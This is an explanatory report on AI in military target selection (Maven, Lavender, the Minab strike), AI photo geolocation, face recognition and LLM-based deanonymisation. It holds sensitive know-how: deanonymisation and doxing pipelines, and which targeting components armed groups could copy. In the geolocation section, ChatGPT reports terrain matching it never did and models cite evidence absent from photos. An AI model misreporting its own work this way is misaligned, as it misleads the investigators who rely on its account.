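Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so deadlier strikes account for only about 19 of the 79 deaths. The change in the share of strikes with casualties could also be due to chance. If the counts were roughly 9 of 64 and 31 of 153, a gap that wide would arise about a quarter of the time even if nothing had changed.

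The study can't show that Maven caused either increase. In March 2017 President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The looser rules were in effect for about nine months of the "before" period, so that period is not a clean baseline. The Pentagon also doesn't usually disclose which strikes used AI. Still, one of Maven's purposes was to find more targets, so one would expect more strikes if it worked.

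Airwars concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and the data support that. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but gave no measurements. Official casualty figures would not help much either. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia from more than a decade of strikes and raids.

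Even the US military may be unable to identify the strikes that used Maven. In February 2024 it hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that Maven had helped identify them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted responsibility. A spokesperson first told Airwars there was no indication that AI had played any part, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described (*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). A log of the targets the software proposed would allow a much better study than the one in Somalia.

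### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel has used two selection systems in Gaza. The Gospel proposes targets such as buildings, and Lavender marks people. According to Airwars, Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets from their apparent links to Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human", apart from stamping approval. Reviewing all 37,000 at that speed would take one person about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

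The main account of Lavender is an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They told Abraham that Lavender gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and that a manual check of several hundred results had found about 90% correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, about 3,700 of them had no real link to Hamas's armed wing or its ally, Islamic Jihad.

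The 90% figure covers only a person's affiliation, not whether the person was at the address or how many relatives were in the building. The officers also said that, early in the war, the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter. If so, many civilians would have died even without mistakes by Lavender.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently and commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. It does acknowledge using the Gospel to recommend targets.

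The dispute over how people used Lavender matters more than the dispute over whether it is an AI system or a database, because a database that scores people can cause the same errors if officers act on the score. Several officers described very short reviews, which makes the reporting credible, but they were anonymous and nobody outside the army has checked the 90% figure. The military could answer much of the criticism by publishing how long reviewers spent on each name and how often they rejected one.

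International negotiations may not settle this question. In November 2026, countries met at the UN to decide whether to start talks on a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny, the definition under discussion covers only systems that both select a target and strike it, which would exclude Maven. By the same logic, it would also exclude Lavender, however brief the human approval.

### The 2026 Iran war and the Minab dispute

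The United States used selection software on a much larger scale in Iran. It struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets.

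The White House said every target was a legitimate military one, but news organisations documented destroyed civilian sites. Nobody has published what share of the 13,000 targets were mistakes, so the argument about AI has centred on the strike on the girls' school in Minab, which killed at least 157 people, according to Airwars (2026).

Officials first blamed people rather than AI for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and others familiar with the campaign, who said in March that the site had probably been on a target list that US analysts had built over decades. The school stood in a Revolutionary Guard compound, and analysts had missed signs of its conversion into a school, including new walls and a separate entrance. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's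 *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but investigators found that the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected.

Later reports made the commanders look worse. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that senior officers bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the officers did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings appeared in the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

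In September a Bloomberg investigation brought AI back into the dispute. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review named overreliance on AI as one cause, along with outdated intelligence and satellite images and staff cuts, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. In October David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

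These accounts are compatible. People created the outdated record, Maven could have recommended the site because of it, and people then approved the strike without checking the record. On this reading, the error began with people, but AI sped up the process in which somebody might have caught it. All of this depends largely on anonymous sources, some of whom may want to protect the software and others the commanders.

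The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency would normally have reviewed all the relevant imagery and intelligence soon afterward, but Cohen found that nobody had ordered this review by early July. A US official said that an independent investigation was meant to replace it. CENTCOM had received that investigation's findings in April but was still examining them.

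### What speed can buy

Defenders of these systems first point to their speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that a team of 20 using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. Fast strikes can disable air defences before the enemy moves or repairs them. But if 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

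Their second argument is that software can check more sources than a person can. A program can search the web for each site, which a person reviewing hundreds in a day won't do. Albergotti argues, for example, that a closer look at satellite pictures or a simple internet search could have prevented the Minab strike, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Software that connected the 2019 note to the target record might also have prevented the strike.

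Third, software doesn't get tired. Pierson compares imagery analysis with radiology, where the most useful AI tools make the first pass and doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis. Analysts freed from scanning would have more time for judgement. The same tools could also look for civilians. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), an analysis of thousands of past incidents, found that one cause of harm was the failure to notice civilians in the area of fire.

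The evidence for speed is much stronger than the evidence for accuracy. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models may do much better, but defenders of machine selection haven't shown that they do in combat. Accurate object recognition also wouldn't have saved the school, because the building was where the records placed it.

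Better access to sources doesn't help if officers override the result, as at Minab, where commanders went ahead after a warning had appeared on the platform. Much therefore depends on whether armies use the time that software saves to check each target or to attack more of them. In the opening days in Iran, they seem to have chosen more attacks. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

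### What armed groups could copy

Maven and Lavender belong to states with large intelligence services. No non-state armed group is publicly known to run a comparable system, though its use would be hard to detect. The parts such a system needs are spreading at very different rates.

| Part | What states use | What open data and general-purpose models supply |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Drones that watch for hours, radar, interception | Satellite pictures that are often hours old, ship and aircraft signals, social media |
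| Merging and ranking | Maven and similar software | Most of the software's basic abilities, without the secret records |
| Identity data | Phone interception, informants, government registers | Labels on public maps, patchy commercial records |
| Communications | Secure military networks | Ordinary phones and messaging apps, which enemies may monitor |
| Weapons | Guided missiles and bombs | Nothing |
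| Damage assessment | Drones, satellites, intelligence reports | Satellite pictures and videos, unless a company withholds them |

The software is probably the easiest part to copy. The Pentagon relied on a commercial language model to sort documents and produce lists. When it barred Anthropic, which had refused to allow autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, it turned to OpenAI and other companies. A group could use a downloadable model for some of the same work.

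Identity data are much harder to get. Abraham's sources said that Lavender drew on mass surveillance of Gaza's population, and a group without such records would be guessing whom to target. A similar lack of data may explain why the Houthis attacked the Star Iris, a ship bound for Iran. Striking a well-known base requires much less identification.

Communications are necessary but can be intercepted, as the calls in the MH17 case were. A group that sends pictures and target lists through commercial services gives its enemies more to intercept.

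Most armed groups also have little use for a long target list. Selection software saves time for analysts who have more possible targets than they can examine, as US analysts did in Iran. A group with a dozen missiles and a few well-known bases in range can choose by hand. It would have more use for the software if it acquired hundreds of accurate, cheap drones, because it would need many aim points and a quick way to see which it had already hit.

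States spend much of their effort on lawyers and review, and a group that doesn't care about killing civilians can skip both. It would need less accuracy than a lawful army. When it made mistakes, the group would lose little more than the wasted weapons, and the rest of the harm would fall on people living near its targets.

A state sponsor could also select the targets itself and send the group their coordinates. The group would then need only a way to receive the coordinates and a weapon that could reach the targets.

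## How well AI can tell where a photograph was taken

Geolocation means working out where someone took a photograph or video from what it shows. Both investigators and stalkers use it. Bellingcat matched buildings and roads by eye to trace the missile launcher that downed flight MH17. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, describe a widely reported stalking case in which reflections in the victim's pupils in a selfie gave away a location. How much AI helps either group depends on how often it finds the right place and how close it gets.

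### The clues people use

People checked photographs this way long before computers could. In 1906 the explorer Frederick Cook claimed the first ascent of Denali, in Alaska, and offered as proof a picture he said showed the summit. According to *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), critics discredited him partly by tracing the picture to a different mountain.

A skilled person starts with clues that rule out most of the world. Vegetation and soil suggest a climate. Cars driving on the left rule out most countries. Outside the tropics, midday shadows point north in the northern hemisphere and south in the southern one, so they can reveal the hemisphere if you know which way the camera faced. Smaller details then narrow the search. For example, short bollards with a vertical reflector and a black cap point to Austria or the former Yugoslavia.

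Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion of GeoGuessr, located a picture of a country road. GeoGuessr is an online game in which players guess the location of Google Street View scenes. A red hipped roof and white walls suggested Spain or Portugal, and trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed the options to northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. He correctly chose Galicia because the signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal.

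Talreja and colleagues collected 800 explanations of this kind from Casapu and two other top players. The players cited infrastructure such as poles and bollards most often, then vegetation and architecture. Finding the exact spot usually also requires comparing the scene with a map. One player used the angles of a ridge and a road to match a scene to a provincial road in San Luis, Argentina.

### Matching and reasoning

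One automated method compares a photograph with a collection of photographs whose locations are known. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and it is trained to produce similar lists for similar places. The program finds the photograph in the collection whose list is closest to the new photograph's and returns its location. No collection covers everywhere, and the program can't return a location that is missing from its collection.

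Developers therefore often divide the world into cells and train the network to predict the cell before it looks for a match. PIGEON, a Stanford system that Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, trained on pictures from 100,000 places, works this way. During training, each cell i receives the target value

exp(−(dᵢ − d₀) / 75),

where dᵢ is the distance in kilometres from the photograph to the centre of cell i, and d₀ is the distance to the centre of the correct cell. The correct cell gets 1, a cell 75 km farther away gets 0.37, and one 300 km farther away gets 0.02. The network thus learns that a near miss is better than a guess on the wrong continent. PIGEON then compares the picture with stored ones in its five likeliest cells. That last comparison raised the share of guesses within 1 km from 1.3% to 4.8%. *Pinpoint* (2026) is a current example of matching, and retrieves candidates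 from several collections before ranking them again.

The other approach uses a multimodal model, which needs no special training for geolocation because its general training data already link road signs, roofs and plants to places. It lists visible clues and proposes a location, and many versions can also search the web. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase, shows how the results vary. Fact-checkers at the news outlet The Paper gave several models a photograph of the Chilean coast. ChatGPT identified a pier, searched the web, and cited a 2023 Chilean decree that mentions a pier and a seafront promenade at Porvenir Bay. Google's Gemini started from lens-shaped clouds, which form when strong, moist wind crosses mountains.

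Web search mainly helps AI refine guesses that are already close. Shi and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to locate 525 photographs. It placed 40 within 1 km of the correct location without search and 58 with it. The number within 25 km went from 206 to 197, a change too small to mean much. The Paper's fact-checkers point out that search can also make an error worse, because it easily turns up more material that supports a wrong guess.

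### How researchers keep score

Researchers measure the distance between each guess and the true location. Half of the guesses are closer than the median error, so it gives little information about the worst ones. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model, had a median error of 9 km but a mean error of 521 km, because a few guesses were on the wrong side of the world.

Researchers also report the share of guesses within a fixed distance, commonly 1 km for the right street or neighbourhood, 25 km for the right city and 200 km for the right region. The area grows much faster than the distance. A circle with a radius of 1 km covers about 3 square kilometres, one of 25 km covers about 2,000, and one of 200 km covers about 126,000, which is nearly the size of England.

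Many studies also use GeoGuessr's scoring rule, which gives a guess d kilometres from the target 5000 × exp(−d/1492.7) points. A guess 500 m away earns 4,998 points and one 5 km away earns 4,983, so the score barely distinguishes finding the right neighbourhood from finding only the right town. Bellingcat added a logarithmic score to its latest test for this reason. Under that score, an improvement from 5 km to 500 m counts as much as one from 500 km to 50 km.

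### From PIGEON to the 2025 tests

In 2023, the PIGEON system had a median error of 44 km on 5,000 Street View locations. It did better than players in the top 0.01% over 458 GeoGuessr matches, and it won all six games against a leading professional. But PIGEON received four pictures at each location, facing in four directions, while an ordinary photograph shows only one direction. A simpler version of the system had a median error of 61 km with four pictures and 131 km with one.

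General-purpose AI models varied in how well they could locate photographs in 2025. In June, Bellingcat gave 20 models 25 travel photographs each and compared them with Google Lens, which searches the web for similar pictures. The Map Room's blog post *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens and the rest did worse. Bellingcat repeated the test in August with 24 models. Google's AI Mode came first, and the newly released GPT-5 did worse than older OpenAI models, according to GIJN's reprint of the results, *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. With only 25 photographs, one picture changes a model's success rate by four percentage points, so small differences in rank mean little.

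In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested geolocation on photographs closer to what a stalker would use. They took 500 iPhone pictures in California, including staged selfies and views of private homes, and compared 13 models with 268 people who had little experience of geolocation but could search the internet. The median error was 37 km for the people, 4.4 km for GPT-5 and 4.6 km for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

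Those medians overstate the models' accuracy because they cover only the photographs for which a model gave a usable answer. People answered 99% of the time and GPT-5 only 78%. GPT-4o had a median of 0.4 km, but it answered just 13% of the time, probably on the easiest pictures. A fairer measure is the share of all photographs located within 1,850 feet (564 m), the distance California law uses to define a precise location. That share was 17% for GPT-5, 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6% for the people.

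The models were less accurate on more private scenes. On average, the share of pictures they located to within 564 m was 11 percentage points lower for pictures of a home than for pictures of a person in public, and almost 3 points lower still for pictures of a person at home. The share was lowest, at 3.5%, for pictures that showed the surroundings only in a reflection.

### The newest results

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) tested how accurately AI models could locate 6,000 outdoor photographs from Flickr without search or any other tool. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest median error, 37 km. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, had almost the same median error, 384 and 385 km. But Kimi K3 found the right neighbourhood more often, placing 16.7% of the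 photographs within 1 km, compared with 9.9% for Sonnet 5.

Bellingcat tested the company's claims the next month. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations*, gave each model 52 previously unpublished photographs, many harder than those in earlier rounds. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 photographs within 1 km of the true location, and the best of them placed over half within 25 km. None came close to finding the exact spot reliably.

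The Paper's November test used ten phone photographs its staff had taken in ten countries. The free version of ChatGPT, which runs on GPT-6, had a median error of 0.39 km. But it missed three pictures by more than 25 km and lost so many points on them that GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, and the Chinese chatbot Doubao both beat it under GeoGuessr's scoring rule.

| Test | Pictures | System | Median error | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km |
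|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haas and colleagues | 5,000 Street View locations, four views each | PIGEON | 44 km | 5% | 40% | 78% |
| Shi and colleagues | 525 ordinary outdoor photographs | Gemini 3 Flash, with search | 9 km | 26% | 58% | 79% |
| Shi and colleagues | the same | GPT-5 mini, with search | 29 km | 17% | 48% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 6,000 Flickr photographs | Claude Mythos Preview, no tools | 37 km | 24% | – | – |
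| Anthropic | the same | Claude Opus 5, no tools | 181 km | 18% | – | – |
| Postma and Ramalho | 52 unpublished photographs | best models | – | at least 19% | over 50% | – |
| 网易 | 10 phone photographs | ChatGPT with GPT-6 | 0.39 km | 60% | 70% | – |

The tests used different photographs and different rules about search, so the table can't be used to rank the models. In the three larger tests from 2026, a strong model placed roughly a fifth to a quarter of photographs within 1 km, but ChatGPT placed 60% of its ten photographs that close. If its true rate were 25%, it would place six or more of the ten within 1 km only about one time in fifty. GPT-6 may be better than the models in the larger tests, or the ten photographs may have been easier.

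### What inflates the scores

Famous places have long inflated scores on these tests because they are easier to locate. A version of Haas and colleagues' system for single photographs placed 14.8% within 1 km on IM2GPS, an early test set made up of landmarks, but only 0.7% on GWS15k, a set of Street View scenes. Shi and colleagues removed landmarks and direct location labels from their 525 photographs, so their 26% is more impressive than the same score would be on a tourist's photographs.

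A system can also do well on a test by recognising places that appear in its training data. Haas and colleagues found that in four older test sets, including IM2GPS, 58% to 77% of the locations were within 100 m of a training photograph, compared with 8% in GWS15k. *Pinpoint* avoids this problem in one of its tests by using only pictures taken more than 1 km from any training picture. GeoSeer advertises that it places 67% of the photographs in another old set, IM2GPS3k, within 1 km, but that set has been public since 2017 and contains many landmarks.

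Memorisation is harder to rule out with general-purpose models, because their developers train them on much of the public internet. Postma and Ramalho avoided the problem by using unpublished photographs. Anthropic used Flickr pictures that had been online for years, but it got similar results when it repeated the test on pictures from after the models' training, so memorisation probably doesn't explain its main findings.

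Accuracy also depends on the region. Models tend to do better in North America and western Europe, which supply more of the pictures and web pages in their training data, than in places people photograph less. A test's average can hide this gap. Of the 525 photographs that Shi and colleagues used, 199 came from North America and 39 from Africa, so the average reflects accuracy in North America more than in Africa.

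### Reasons that don't hold up

A model can name the right country and give false reasons for it. Talreja and colleagues asked models to explain their answers and scored each explanation from 0 to 100 by how well it matched an expert's. The score combines how many of the model's reasons the expert also gave with how many of the expert's reasons the model gave. Experts averaged 57 against one another, since they notice different things. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. As a control, the researchers gave a language model the correct city but no picture, and its explanations scored 18. Two small downloadable models that were given the picture, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, scored 24 and 22.

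The models often chose a place and then listed evidence for it. Some of that evidence wasn't in the picture, and some was there but common to many countries. Models also described work they had not done. In The Paper's test, ChatGPT described matching three-dimensional terrain in Google Earth, but later acknowledged that it had never done so. Investigators have to check such explanations against the picture, which uses up some of the time the model saved.

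An early mistake can lead an AI model to make others. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, Aisvarya Chandrasekar describes how models that got a photograph's location wrong often went on to get its date and photographer wrong too. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were shown a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town and fixed on a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, and Opus 5 answered Melbourne after much contradictory reasoning. The more capable Mythos 5 placed the pub correctly.

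### Comparison with skilled people

Anthropic concluded that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs. It had no human scores for its own pictures, so it compared the models with GeoGuessr's top players, whose median error Haas and colleagues reported as 151 km. Those players could look around each scene, which helped them. But the game gets harder with every round, and Haas and colleagues' model, PIGEON, made larger errors in those matches than on its own test set. Anthropic's Flickr photographs also include many landmarks. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the models would beat the same players on the same pictures.

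Talreja and colleagues tested experts and models on the same kind of scene. Their three experts named the right country 97%, 97% and 90% of the time, compared with 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and 88% for GPT-5. Newer models are stronger and may have closed this gap. The experts also had an advantage they would lose outside the game, because some of their clues came from Street View itself, such as the camera quality and the car that carries the camera.

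The Californian test showed a different result for people with little training. When considering stalkers, that comparison matters more than the one with champions, because few stalkers have a champion's skill.

The clearest gains are in time and cost. Shi and colleagues spent $95.38 to locate their 525 photographs with Gemini 3 Flash, or about 18 cents each, which would pay for about half a minute of a person's work at $20 an hour. Postma and Ramalho found that the best models could narrow down a location faster than a person under some conditions. According to Willison (2025), Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, compared AI to an electric whisk, which does the same job faster but leaves the cook to check the result. Such a tool suits an investigator who will confirm the spot against satellite pictures, as people who check war footage do, but it also suits a stalker who doesn't mind being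 wrong.

### An ordinary holiday photograph

Suppose someone posts an outdoor holiday photo with no caption, landmark or location data. Based on Shi and colleagues' results, a cheap model with web search has about a one-in-four chance of locating it to within 1 km and a better-than-even chance of locating it to within 25 km. Someone using the model would usually learn the right city or stretch of coast, and sometimes the right street.

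A circle with a 1 km radius still contains about 31,000 people in a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, but on an empty coast it may contain one hotel. Real viewers also often have a caption, a date or an earlier post, which may already give the town. The tests left these out.

Covering up signs in a photograph hides its location less than people might expect. Signs appeared in Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning for 69% of the pictures it located within 1 km. But when Shi and colleagues removed the most revealing details from every picture, the share that GPT-5 mini located within 1 km fell only from 17% to 11%, and the share within 25 km fell from 48% to 44%. Plants, terrain and building style were enough to find the area.

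The risk grows with the number of pictures. If each has an independent 26% chance of being placed within 1 km, the probability that at least one of ten is placed that closely is about 95%. The true figure is lower because the chances aren't fully independent: a model that misplaces one picture of an island will probably misplace the next. The viewer also has to work out which of the ten answers is right.

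Holiday pictures do less harm when travellers post them after returning home, because they then reveal only a place the travellers have left. A picture taken in someone's own garden can reveal their address for years. All 525 photographs in the test by Shi and colleagues were outdoor scenes, so the results provide little evidence about how well AI can locate a close-up of a meal or the inside of a hotel room.

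## How well AI can identify and follow a private person

Knowing where a photograph was taken to within a kilometre doesn't reveal who is in it. To identify the person, a stranger has to link them to a record that includes their name. Software can make that link from the person's face, their writing, or their phone's location history.

### How a face search works

Face recognition software finds the face in a picture and rotates and scales it to a standard position. A neural network then turns the face into a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person, much as geolocation networks produce similar lists for pictures of the same place. The software compares the new list with those of the faces in a stored collection and returns every face whose similarity is above a threshold. The name comes from whatever accompanies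 the stored picture, such as a police record or a company's staff page.

A face search returns more false matches as the collection grows. If two different people pass the match threshold with probability f, a search of N people returns N × f wrong ones on average. Even at one false match per million comparisons, a search of a billion faces returns about 1,000 false matches. The correct face may be among the results, or it may not be in the collection.

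| Chance of a false match per comparison | 18,000 faces (a large police watchlist) | 19 million (UK custody photographs) | 1 billion (a web collection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.018 wrong people per search | 19 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 5 billion | 0.000004 | 0.004 | 0.2 |

The lower rate comes from *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), a report by the US standards agency NIST. The rate is based on searches of 12 million police photographs in which about one search in 400 returned a wrong person. At a higher threshold, where only one search in 1,000 returned a wrong person, the two best algorithms missed 3% to 5% of the people who were in the collection, and the other algorithms compared missed more than 8%.

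The formula also uses the same chance of a false match for every pair of people, but twins, siblings and lookalikes pass a threshold that nearly everyone else fails. When a strict search returns the wrong person, that person therefore tends to resemble the target.

### How accurate face search is now

Picture quality affects accuracy more than almost anything else. With good portraits, the best algorithms in the 2021 test failed to put the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches. With photographs from self-service kiosks, which often cut off part of the face or caught people looking down, even the better algorithms often failed in more than 20% of searches. The software has improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, reported that its newest entry in the NIST test made over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry, but gave no absolute error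 rates. A picture taken across a street probably resembles the kiosk photographs more than the portraits.

The best public evidence on police use comes from Britain. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software that searches the Police National Database, using 401 volunteers and about 180,000 other custody photographs. With no minimum similarity score set, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. That figure covers only people who were in the collection, and the same kind of search for anyone else would always return a wrong person.

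At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no wrong people and found 91.9% of the right ones. At 0.8, it returned wrong people in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

Police chiefs learned of this bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Some of the lost matches must have been correct, so the complaint had some basis. But the police noticed the missing leads at once, whereas a wrong lead takes up an investigator's time and may never appear in any statistic.

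The government refused to give the current threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the threshold police use, so that threshold must be looser than 0.9. It also says that trained staff check every result, police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and the government has bought replacement software. Testers found settings at which the replacement shows no significant difference between groups.

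Live face recognition compares passers-by with a short watchlist, and has a much better record. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's cameras in 2024–25 were correct and led to 962 arrests. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found that another such system recognised 89% of the listed people who walked past. It estimated one false alert per 57,000 recognition opportunities with 1,800 faces on the list, and one per 5,700 with 18,000. Both estimates are rough, because the laboratory scaled them down from a test with 180,000 faces by assuming that false alerts grow in proportion to the list, and only three people in that test set off a false alert.

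### Wrongful arrests

When face recognition software wrongly matches an innocent person to a suspect, the two will usually look alike to a police officer too. If officers then put that person's photograph in a line-up with people who look less like the suspect, a witness will probably choose it. That choice adds little evidence to the software's match, because both rest on the same resemblance. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, count at least seven people whom US police wrongly arrested after such line-ups.

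Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union, list 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States between 2019 and 2025. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed a security-camera picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and sent back her name. Detectives compared the pictures themselves and didn't check whether she had been in Maryland.

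Other errors were just as easy to catch. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the picture was visibly not pregnant. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man they wanted. A Florida man named Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the crime scene, and licence-plate scans had not recorded his car anywhere near it, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

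The ACLU's list omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom a Kentucky detective arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed in November 2026 and wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The cases don't give an error rate, because nobody has counted all the searches that US police run or the correct arrests that followed. They do show that a human check fails when the person checking already believes the match.

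British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match. Live cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, and he says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

### Public face search and the Harvard glasses

Members of the public can also search for faces, and some have done so to harass people. In 2016 users of a Russian forum ran pictures of women who had appeared in pornography through FindFace, a service that searched profiles on the social network VKontakte. They then contacted some of the women's relatives and friends. In 2020 the New York Times reported that the billionaire John Catsimatidis had used an app from Clearview AI, which presented itself as a police supplier, to find out who was having dinner with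 his daughter.

In autumn 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed how little equipment it takes to identify a private person. They connected Meta's camera glasses, which look like ordinary Ray-Bans, to the public face-search service PimEyes and some other tools. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* describes how the system went automatically from a face to a name, phone number and home address. PimEyes matched the faces, and the students' own work was mostly connecting existing services so that nobody had to read search results.

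The videos also show how knowing a person's name can help a stranger pose as an acquaintance. Henkel and Kremer (2024), of the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, describe Ardayfio greeting a woman he had never met by name at an underground station and suggesting that they knew each other through a local foundation. She agreed and stood up to greet him. WBUR (2025) spoke to Kashif Hoda, whom one of the students had approached at the same station with details of his work. A month later, Hoda learned from the viral video how the student had known them.

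The students called the project a public awareness campaign and did not intend to release the software. Techlicious judged that others could easily recreate it. The videos show people for whom it worked, so we can't tell from them how often it would work. If someone had no photograph online linked to their name, the software would have either failed to identify them or given them a lookalike's name.

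### From writing to a name

People who hide their face online still write about their jobs, hobbies and home towns. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could infer such traits from ordinary posts. In one of their examples, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and the model infers Melbourne, which is known for this way of turning across traffic. On 520 Reddit profiles, GPT-4, the best model of the time, gave the right answer for traits such as age, place and income up to 85% of the time. People had decided the right answers by reading the profiles, so the score measures agreement with careful human readers. Knowing someone's city, age and job also leaves many candidates.

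*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested the remaining step, identifying a particular person from their traits. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and had a language model remove names, links and usernames from their profiles. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify them. It named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. When it did give a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

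The researchers then built a method that works through large collections of accounts without searching the web. A model summarises each account, software shortlists the accounts with the most similar summaries, and a stronger model compares the shortlisted accounts and rates its confidence, so that the attacker can discard weak matches.

| Test | People sought | Candidates | Share correctly identified |
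|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News account to real name | 338 | open web | 67% at 90% precision |
| LinkedIn page to Hacker News account | 987 | 89,000 | 45.1% at 99% precision |
| One Reddit user's posts before and after a year's gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | about a third at 99% precision |
| One Reddit user's film posts in different forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% at 99% precision |

In the LinkedIn test, an older statistical method found 0.1% of the accounts, and the shortlist alone found 4.4%. Most of the gain came from the model that compared the candidates. In the film test, people who wrote more were easier to identify. At 90% precision, the method identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of forums and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

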